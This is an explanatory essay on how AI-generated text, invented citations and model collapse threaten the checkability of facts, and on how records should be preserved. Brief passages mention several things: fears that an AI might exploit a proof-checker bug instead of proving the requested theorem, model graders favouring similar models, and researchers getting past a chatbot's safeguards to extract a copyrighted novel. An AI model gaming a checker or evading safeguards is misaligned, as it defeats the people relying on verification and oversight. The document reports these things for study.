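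Both figures cover everything online, including pages from long before ChatGPT, and the share is higher among new pages. Of the pages in Pew Research Center's July sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that a program can read, according to Pew, and those pages may not resemble the rest. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University also arrived at about 35% for new English-language websites in mid-2025, using a sample from the Wayback Machine, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

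Graphite, a company that helps websites rank in search results, found a higher share among articles, including those in the form of lists. It sampled 55,400 dated English pages from Common Crawl. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were written mainly by models, and the share has stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). False alarms can't explain much of this, because the three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, according to Graphite's *Five Percent*. But articles are easy to produce in bulk, so the figure probably overstates the share among new pages of all kinds.

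The machine-written share of new pages, as measured by Graphite, has levelled off, while the share of all pages is rising faster than before. Both can be true because old pages keep disappearing. When new pages replace ones that people wrote in 2015, the machine-written share of the web rises even if the share among new pages stays the same. Owners can also raise it by rewriting old pages with a chatbot.

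Machine-written text is least common on the sites that readers most need for checking official facts. *The uneven rise* estimates that it makes up about 6% of pages on US government (.gov) and university (.edu) sites, compared with 30% on .com sites. The share is 12% on the few hundred sites that other important sites link to most, and 28% on the least-linked nine-tenths of sites, which include many small businesses. Tarn Hollow's own results page is therefore more likely to be human-written than the "water quality guide" that contradicts it.

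AI answers draw on both kinds of site. *Synthetic Sources?* tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and Pangram classed about 16% of the distinct sources in their answers as machine-written. This share doesn't measure errors, and as on Wikipedia, people probably wrote some of the flagged pages and used a chatbot only to tidy them up.

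### References to papers that don't exist

Invented scholarly references are easier to count than false claims across the web, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In May 2026 The Lancet published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who checked 97 million references in biomedical papers. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to ThePrint. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that it reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

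The audit checked only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. When the program flagged a reference as invented, it was right 91% of the time, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The team did not measure how many invented references the program missed, and it could not tell what caused them. Practical Neurology lists careless use of AI, businesses that sell fake papers, and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

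Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and found far more invented references. They searched scholarly databases and Google Scholar for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Some real references also fail such a search, so the team measured how much the failure rate had risen since before chatbots. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the collection that Topaz used, and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for working papers in law and the social sciences. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

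In Topaz's audit, about 0.004% of the references checked were invented. The share of affected papers in 2025 was about twice the average for the whole period, so a reasonable estimate for that year is about 0.008%. Zhao's estimate is about thirty times higher. Topaz's method misses invented references that have no PubMed identifier, while Zhao's would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, because their search allowed for spelling mistakes and looked only for invented titles. The true rate for biomedicine probably lies between the two estimates, and it rose quickly in both studies.

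A badly designed count can greatly overstate the number of invented citations. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing. In November, İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) replaced this figure with 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text broke real identifiers. None of the 939 citations it flagged corresponded to an invented reference. Nine of the 13 invented references were in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

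Nine of the 13 references mixed parts of real papers with invented authors and changed titles or journals, and another gave its author as "The AI Guy". Two of the nine carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that checked only identifiers would have accepted them.

Other fields have similar problems. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports invented references in about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references confirmed by hand in the proceedings of the main computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

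Journals rarely remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) with their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged had not been corrected.

### Requests for documents that never existed

People also bring invented references to libraries and archives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used historical archive, published a warning about this in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* says that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. Two of the invented sources are the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, according to Scientific American's *AI Slop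 Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*.

Few counts exist of AI-generated requests to libraries. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and some of these cite books or documents that don't exist. beSpacific's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* quotes Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, as saying it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

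A published book normally appears in other libraries' catalogues, so a librarian who finds it in none of them can be fairly confident that it doesn't exist. Archive records are harder to check because archives hold letters and files that exist in only one copy, and some boxes may have no detailed list of contents. If a chatbot sent the Tarn Hollow buyer to the county archive for a "1987 lead pipe survey", the archivist might search for a day and still not be able to rule out that the survey exists.

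### How an invention acquires a source

The imaginary guide's "14 of 60" became more convincing once a chatbot could cite a source for it. This is an example of circular citation, in which a model makes up a claim, somebody publishes it on a website or in a paper, and a search engine or scholarly database lists it. When another person asks an AI system about the subject, the system finds the page or paper and cites it as support.

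Late in 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", an article he had supposedly published in 2021. The cited journal is real and he writes about those subjects, but he never wrote the article. When he searched for the title, he found it again with a co-author, a different journal and a different year (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*).

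Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that one version of a nonexistent article had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists and labels them "[CITATION]". An article that nobody wrote can get an entry this way, and an author who finds the entry may copy it. Tay points out that ghost references existed before language models, so a model may not have produced the first citation of this article. But Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of such entries has climbed steeply since 2024.

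A team that included the researcher Osmanovic Thunström tested how easily a false page gets into AI answers. In early 2024 the team made up a disease called bixonimania and published two blog posts and two research reports about it. The reports' lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser". Chatbots later described the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. People made up this disease, but the chatbots would have had no more evidence against one made up by a model.

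AI models write Grokipedia and also cite it. According to The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, the marketing software company Ahrefs found references to Grokipedia in more than 263,000 chatbot answers, although it remained a minor source overall.

A reader can break the circle only with outside evidence. Williamson could do this at once because he knew what he had written, but anyone else would have to check the journal's own contents page for 2021.

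### Why training on machine-written text can narrow a model

Invented claims can also reach later models through training. Zhao and colleagues found invented references in open papers, and they point out that AI companies often train on those same papers. Beyond individual false claims, researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

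A simple model of human height shows how this happens. Suppose the first model is a bell curve with the same average and variance (the average squared distance from the average) as the measured heights of 100 people. The second model is a bell curve fitted in the same way to 100 heights drawn at random from the first curve, and each later model is fitted to 100 heights drawn from the curve before it.

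Any 100 samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so their variance is on average 99/100 of the variance of the curve they came from. The expected variance shrinks by 1% in each generation, and after 100 generations it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37% of the original.

The extremes disappear first. In the original population, about 4.6% of people are more than two standard deviations taller or shorter than average. In a curve with 37% of the original variance, only 0.1% of people have such heights.

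Statisticians can correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but only because the curve becomes far too wide in a few runs. In a typical run, the variance still falls to a little over a third of the original.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The paper drew wide attention, but the model was very small by today's standards, and this experiment discarded the human text at each generation.

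### What happens when the human text stays

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that discarding the human text was unrealistic, because new text on the web is added to the old. In the bell-curve example, each model would fit its curve to the original 100 people plus the 100 samples from every earlier model. The first generation still loses 1% of the variance, but the second loses a quarter of 1%, the third a ninth of 1%, and generation *k* loses 1/*k*² of 1%, because each new batch of samples is a smaller part of the total. The combined loss never exceeds about 1.6%, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

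| Generation | Variance left if new samples replace the old | Variance left if new samples are added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, a standard method for fitting straight-line relationships. When each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded π²/6 times that of a model trained on the original data alone. Their experiments with small language models and models of images and molecules followed the same pattern. The original data in the language experiment were children's stories written by OpenAI's models, so that experiment tested the effect of accumulation but not the value of human writing.

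The proof assumes that the original data stay complete, that every generation adds the same amount, and that each model trains on everything. The first assumption is realistic for an established AI company, which can keep its own copies of pages that later disappear from the web. A new company has to rely on what Common Crawl and other archives saved. Training on everything is less realistic, because it costs more with each generation.

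In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues limited each model to a sample of fixed size from the growing pool. Performance declined slowly but did not collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found that, in a simplified setting, if a fixed share of the training data is machine-written, even 1%, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, which limits the error but doesn't imply that it will keep falling.

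In practice, developers select the text they train on, though these results assume that they take in machine-written text unchecked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used a model to score web pages for educational value and kept about 8% of a very large collection drawn from Common Crawl. Models trained on the selection did better on tests of knowledge. A filter like this selects for quality, so a good machine-written page can pass it.

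Developers also produce training text on purpose. According to Microsoft's technical report on its Phi-4 model (2024), 40% of the training mixture was text that models wrote from scratch, and another 15% was web pages that models had rewritten. Phi-4 beat its teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on tests of science and mathematics. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had its R1 model write several solutions to each mathematics problem and kept only those with the right answer. Smaller models trained on these solutions became much better at mathematics.

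Checking a model's output before training on it adds information that the output alone lacks. Feng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) with a numerical calculation and with news summaries. In both tasks, models trained on unchecked output collapsed. Selecting the better outputs prevented this, even when the program that selected them made mistakes.

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, even as the machine-written share of the web has risen from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter. Leading models have therefore not collapsed, and developers have good ways to avoid collapse. But training on selected machine-written text has succeeded mostly in subjects where a program can check the answer. A filter can detect that a page about Tarn Hollow's water is well written, but it can't determine whether the number should be 4 or 14. Facts like this one, which few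 pages mention, correspond to the extremes of the bell curve, and a model can lose them while its average performance keeps improving.

The web may also be losing variety. The Imperial, Internet Archive and Stanford team tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text and found support for two: that pages are becoming more alike in meaning and more positive in tone.

### Collections from before ChatGPT

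Physicists who build sensitive radiation detectors have sometimes used steel from old ships, because steel made after the first nuclear tests contained traces of fallout. The programmer John Graham-Cumming used this steel as an analogy for a website that lists collections of text, images and code from before chatbots became common. Such collections are valuable because nobody can make more of them and people almost certainly created nearly everything they contain.

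*The uneven rise* supports this with a test that ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 random pages from Common Crawl's 2019 to 2021 collections. The detector flagged two of them.

Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and the Wikimedia Foundation all have date-stamped copies of online text from before ChatGPT's release, and in 2020 the code-sharing site GitHub put a copy of its public software in an Arctic vault. AI companies presumably have private copies of their early training text. Smaller projects have frozen their data. In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use words in dozens of languages, because machine-written text had made newer web data unreliable.

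The date of the archived copy matters, not the date printed on the page. A site owner can have a chatbot rewrite an article in 2026 and leave "12 May 2019" at the top. A copy archived in 2019 rules this out if there is a way to prove when it was made, such as a hash published at the time.

Text from before 2022 may still be inaccurate or machine-written. People made plenty of mistakes, and simple programs were already filling web pages with templates and rough translations. Old collections also contain nothing about later events, so they cover a smaller share of readers' questions every year.

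## Which AI answers need an outside record to be checked

Readers can check some AI answers without an outside record. A program can check a chatbot's proof of a theorem, and a laboratory can test a water filter it recommends. But to check an answer that Tarn Hollow found lead in 4 of 60 homes in March 2021, the reader needs a document from that time.

| Claim | How someone could check it | What must still exist |
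|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Run the proof through a checking program | The proof, and an agreed statement of the theorem |
| A filter removes lead from water | Test the filter again | The filter and a description of the method |
| A published number came from a certain recipe | Follow the recipe and compare | The published number |
| A state accepts mail ballots until a certain day | Read the law or the official notice | The current official text |
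| Tarn Hollow found lead in 4 of 60 homes in March 2021 | Read the laboratory's report | The report, with its date and origin |
| The town's page once gave the figure as "4 of 60" | Read a copy made at the time | A dated capture |

### Proofs that a program can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. Other mathematicians were sure within a day that it was correct.

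Alpöge had released a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel rejects a bad step whoever wrote it, so the author can be careless, dishonest or a language model.

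The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on Alpöge's proof. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he proved was the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

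Sutherland (2026) published the results of the checks as they came in, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code had 175,187 parts, and one independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a version of the AI that had helped to find the proof. Claude only started ordinary programs, which other people also ran without it. Its involvement would have been a serious weakness if Sutherland had asked for its opinion instead.

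Proof checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner, who wrote one of the two proven checkers, has never seen an AI do this unless it was told to. The usual defence is to use several separately written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

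No checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns whole numbers greater than zero, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. According to the post, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, or 13%, came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so.

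The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and well known. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. A mathematician would check them against the definitions in published books and papers. So even when a computer has checked a proof's logic, people need human records to confirm what the proof means.

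Running a check can also take more equipment than a reader has. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he finished on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

### Measurements and recalculations

Anyone with the equipment and a description of the method can repeat a measurement of something that still exists and hasn't changed, such as the boiling point of a liquid. But a second measurement rarely matches the first exactly. Suppose one in 15 homes in a large town had lead in its water, the rate Tarn Hollow found. If the town tested another 60 homes at random the next day, it would find lead in exactly 4 of them only about a fifth of the time.

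A new test of Tarn Hollow's water can't confirm the 2021 result. If the laboratory kept the bottles from 2021, a chemist could test them again, but would have to rely on the labels as a record of where and when the water was collected.

Sometimes a calculation can replace a missing record of the past. Digital signatures let a computer confirm that a message or a software update is genuine. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted what is now the most widely used elliptic-curve standard for them. The standard contains numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the NSA chose them to create a secret weakness. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that Weis asked NIST for its documents about the seeds, and that the agency replied in September 2019 that it had none.

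Human memory was the best remaining evidence of where the ECDSA curve seeds came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had computed the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried for years to find the phrase. In October 2026, a Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from a common random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock.

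In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he tested this, three years after offering a reward for the answer. He wrote his own program, which gives the generator a clock reading, takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed and rejects the unsuitable ones. With a clock reading of 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the standard's best-known curves. Six clock readings produce ten published seeds.

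A coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and no published seed came later than the 7,026th candidate for its clock reading, so the recipe allows about 4.4 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds. The chance that the recipe would produce one particular seed by accident is therefore about

4.4 × 10¹¹ / 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

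The calculation settled the question without the NSA's files, but it needed the seeds that NIST published in 2000. If no copy of the standard had survived, Valsorda would have had nothing to compare his results with. The recipe gives about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and nobody knows why the NSA left out the rest. The calculation also can't show who ran the program or whether the computer's clock was right. But it nearly rules out the secret weakness, because choosing among clock readings and valid seeds would have given the NSA only about a billion options, far too few for the trick that critics had described.

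### Events, wording and rules

Most past events can't be checked by calculation. Nobody can compute how many Tarn Hollow homes had lead in their water in 2021, or what a newspaper printed before it changed an article. Checking exact wording requires the original document, since a single changed word matters. Gemini, Google's chatbot, once quoted a satirical programme on French public radio and added words that aren't in the broadcaster's transcript. People could discover the addition only because the transcript existed.

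No experiment could reveal an official rule such as a mail-ballot deadline, because the deadline is whatever the law sets. A chatbot that gives last year's deadline may be repeating a statement that used to be true.

### How an answer gets its links, and where this fails

When an AI system uses retrieval, the language model typically marks which of the retrieved passages each sentence of its answer comes from, and software turns the marks into links. This can go wrong in several ways. The model may write out an address itself instead of using one from the search. The page may have moved or changed since the search system copied it. The model may also add something from its training to a sentence and still attach the link.

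One of the largest studies of these failures is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, significant problems with sources in 31%, and significant problems with accuracy in 20%.

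Gemini gave more than half of the answers with serious sourcing problems. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two chatbots, so without Gemini the combined rate would have been about 18%. The questions told each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. In response, Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster and then linked to another site or to nothing. It might do this less often for a user who gave no such instruction.

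The raters worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and the study had no human-written answers for comparison. It also tested models that are now out of date. Among the BBC's share of the answers, 37% had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier round of the same test.

The broadcasters found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT had invented web addresses, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, worried that readers who got an error message when they followed a link on a controversial subject would think it had quietly removed the article. Readers can't easily tell an invented address from the address of a real page that has disappeared. Zhang tested addresses cited by AI systems and found that between 12% and 16% no longer worked.

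A web archive helps, though not equally in both directions. A capture proves that the page existed, while a missing capture is weaker evidence. Suppose that half of 100 failing addresses are inventions and half are real pages that have gone. If the Wayback Machine had rescued 62% of the real ones, as in Pew's full set, 50 invented and 19 real addresses would have no capture, so

50 / (50 + 19) ≈ 72%

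of the addresses without a capture would be inventions. The other 28% would be real pages that the archive had missed.

A working link in an AI answer may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim it is attached to. ChatGPT gave Swiss journalists a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of its numbers were in neither of the two sources it cited. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial citations". In an answer for Belgium's VRT about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine links but used only three. The other six included articles about train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

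Some links can't be checked in practice. Ukraine's Suspilne reported links to front pages, which change all the time. Other links led to paywalls. In one Gemini answer, the link for a claim about Elon Musk led to Wikipedia, which led to a Le Monde article behind a paywall.

A missing page can also mislead a chatbot. Perplexity searched the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, found nothing about Musk giving a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't given one. As more news sites block crawlers and more pages disappear, chatbots will have more chances to treat a failed search as evidence that something didn't happen.

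Few readers check AI answers. Only one in four ChatGPT users report clicking through to links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). The share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

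### Newer tests

Tests from 2026 suggest that chatbots still have trouble with facts that change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the central falsehoods on its more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some changed their answers from day to day. A reader who asks once can't see these changes, and someone who asks the next day can't recover the first answer unless somebody saved it.

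In a separate exercise in August, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images that were circulating online. Some gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published an article on the subject. Publishing a correct record doesn't guarantee that an AI will find it or use it over other sources.

McQue reports a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, close to the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found in June with different questions. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average.

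Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. But the nonprofit got similar results on the website. Microsoft has since changed how Copilot answers election questions. Voters could have avoided these errors by reading the state's official page.

### Why a second chatbot may add little

Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong only 1% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But they may have learned from the same faulty page. Let *r* be the fraction of the first chatbot's errors that the second shares for this kind of reason. On the remaining errors, the second is still wrong 10% of the time by coincidence. The chance that both are wrong is

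0.1*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*).

The house buyer mainly wants to know how far to trust an answer that both chatbots give. A question like "how many homes?" has many wrong answers, so two unrelated mistakes will usually differ and alert the buyer. A shared mistake gives no such warning, because both chatbots give the same wrong answer. The last column below assumes that unrelated mistakes always differ.

| Share of errors in common (*r*) | Both wrong | Wrong when the two agree |
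|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If two chatbots share half of their errors, consulting the second reduces the risk from 10% to 5.5%. This is useful, but the risk is still far higher than the 1% the buyer might expect from two independent sources.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured part of this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and both models pick one of the three wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure leaves out questions that only one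 of the two models got wrong, so it is not a value of *r*. Test questions also differ from questions about a small town.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. When language models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about using one chatbot to grade another.

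The voting test shows that the models' errors don't overlap completely. If ChatGPT was wrong on 10% of questions and Claude on about 33%, and both answered the same questions, then Claude alone was wrong on at least 23% of them. A voter who asked both would have seen them disagree on many of the questions Claude got wrong, but wouldn't have known which to believe.

Searching the web can reduce the overlap or increase it. Two chatbots may both be right if they find Tarn Hollow's page, but both will answer "14 of 60" if they find the "water quality guide". Chatbots often rely on the same few sites. Canada's French-language broadcaster counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers for the EBU study, and 58% were Wikipedia pages. That share may be unusually high because the broadcaster's parent is suing OpenAI, which could affect the sources ChatGPT uses.

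Breitner's checkers are more independent because programmers wrote them separately for this purpose, and all of them read the same complete proof. A second chatbot can do something similar if the buyer gives it the town's page and asks whether the page supports the claim. The chatbot could still misread the page, but it doesn't have to recall the answer, and the buyer can read the same passage.

### Can a model be the record?

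Models preserve part of the disappearing pages they learned from. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, gave models the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether they continued them word for word. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights (the numbers adjusted during training), could reproduce at least 1% of its training text this way. Larger models reproduced more, and models were much more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times in the training text.

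In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*, by Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, reported how much of the first Harry Potter novel could be extracted from AI models. The team could measure this because they had the book to compare with the models' output. After getting past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they extracted about 96% of the novel in nearly its original wording. From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 they got only 4% before the model refused to continue.

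Models best retain text that occurs many times, and such text, like the Harry Potter books, usually has many other copies. A model is least likely to preserve text like Tarn Hollow's results, which were on one page, even though that is where it would be most useful as a backup.

Language models are also less reliable on facts that appear in few training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a quiz. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Today's models have learned far more facts than BLOOM, which dates from 2022. Bigger models can reliably learn rarer facts, but some facts are still too rare for them.

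Even a correct answer from memory has no traceable source or date. During training, each passage slightly changes many weights, and later passages change the same weights again. Nothing in the finished model links the figure "4 of 60" to the town's page or to April 2021. A model can add "according to the town's 2021 report", but it generates that citation the same way it generates the figure, so the citation may also be wrong.

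Developers can recover some of this information from outside the model. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a model's answer and finds passages in the training text with the same wording, usually within seconds. The institute can offer this because it publishes the text its models learned from. The tool searches that saved text, so a match shows only that the wording was there, not that the model got the answer from it.

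A saved copy of a model has some value as a record of the model itself. A historian in 2050 could ask a model from 2026 the questions people asked in 2026 and see roughly what answers they got. The answers would be good evidence of what chatbots told people about Tarn Hollow, but poor evidence about its water.

### When the AI is right and the record is wrong

People sometimes trust human records too much, and AI is good at finding errors in them. The story about the joke phrase came from people close to the events, and it was wrong. Axiom Math, which produced the formal classification of finite simple groups, found mistakes, most of them minor, that human readers had missed in the published arguments. Suspilne told the EBU that the Ukrainian-language Wikipedia often contains errors. A chatbot that always followed the written record would repeat these errors.

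Chatbots answer some questions that need a record well. In the EBU study, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still rising as reports came in. For a stable, widely reported fact, a chatbot's memory may be more reliable than a random web page.

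This is a good reason to let AI examine records, but a weak reason to do without them. The corrections to the seeds story and the group theory papers persuaded people because anyone could repeat the calculation or run the proof checker, not because Claude or Axiom's system had announced the answer. Where no such check is possible, a correction has to come from a better record, as when the Daily Gleaner of 1986 settled the date Bob Marley's home became a museum.

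Suppose the laboratory in Tarn Hollow had mixed up its samples. An AI comparing all 60 readings might notice that two houses on different streets had results identical to the third decimal place, and the laboratory could then check its notes. The AI could notice the match only if the town had kept the readings as well as the total.

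## How to keep copies that do not fail together

Suppose Tarn Hollow has kept all 60 readings and wants them to last. Extra copies of the file help very little if one event could destroy them all.

### What another copy is worth

Suppose each of three copies has a 5% chance of disappearing over ten years, and nobody replaces lost copies. If the losses are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

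Now add an event that would destroy every copy at once, such as the server company closing the town's account. If *q* is the chance of that event, *p* the chance of losing each copy separately and *n* the number of copies, then

chance of losing everything = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ.

The shared event may happen, or it may not happen and the copies may all disappear separately anyway.

| Copies | No shared event | Shared event 0.1% likely | Shared event 1% likely |
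|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.1% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.35% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

If the shared event is 1% likely, a third copy lowers the risk only from 1.25% to 1.01%, and a hundred copies would not bring it below 1%. Putting the third copy out of the event's reach does far more. If two copies stay on the town's server and one goes to the county library, the chance of losing all three is

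(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05²) × 0.05 ≈ 0.06%,

about a sixteenth of the risk with all three on the server.

These percentages are invented, and *q* is hard to measure because such events are rare. But unless such events are extremely unlikely, *q* matters more than *p*ⁿ once there are two or three copies. Someone with three copies should therefore look for what they have in common before making a fourth. Copies in three countries may belong to one organisation, which can go bankrupt or lose a lawsuit. Three organisations may run the same software, with the same security flaw, or depend on the same government's grants. Disks of the same model bought together may also wear out at about the same time.

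According to LOCKSS, a preservation programme at Stanford University's libraries, the most common causes of data loss are attacks and users' mistakes. Both can reach every connected copy. If a clerk accidentally deletes the readings and the backup synchronises every night, the backup will have lost them too by morning.

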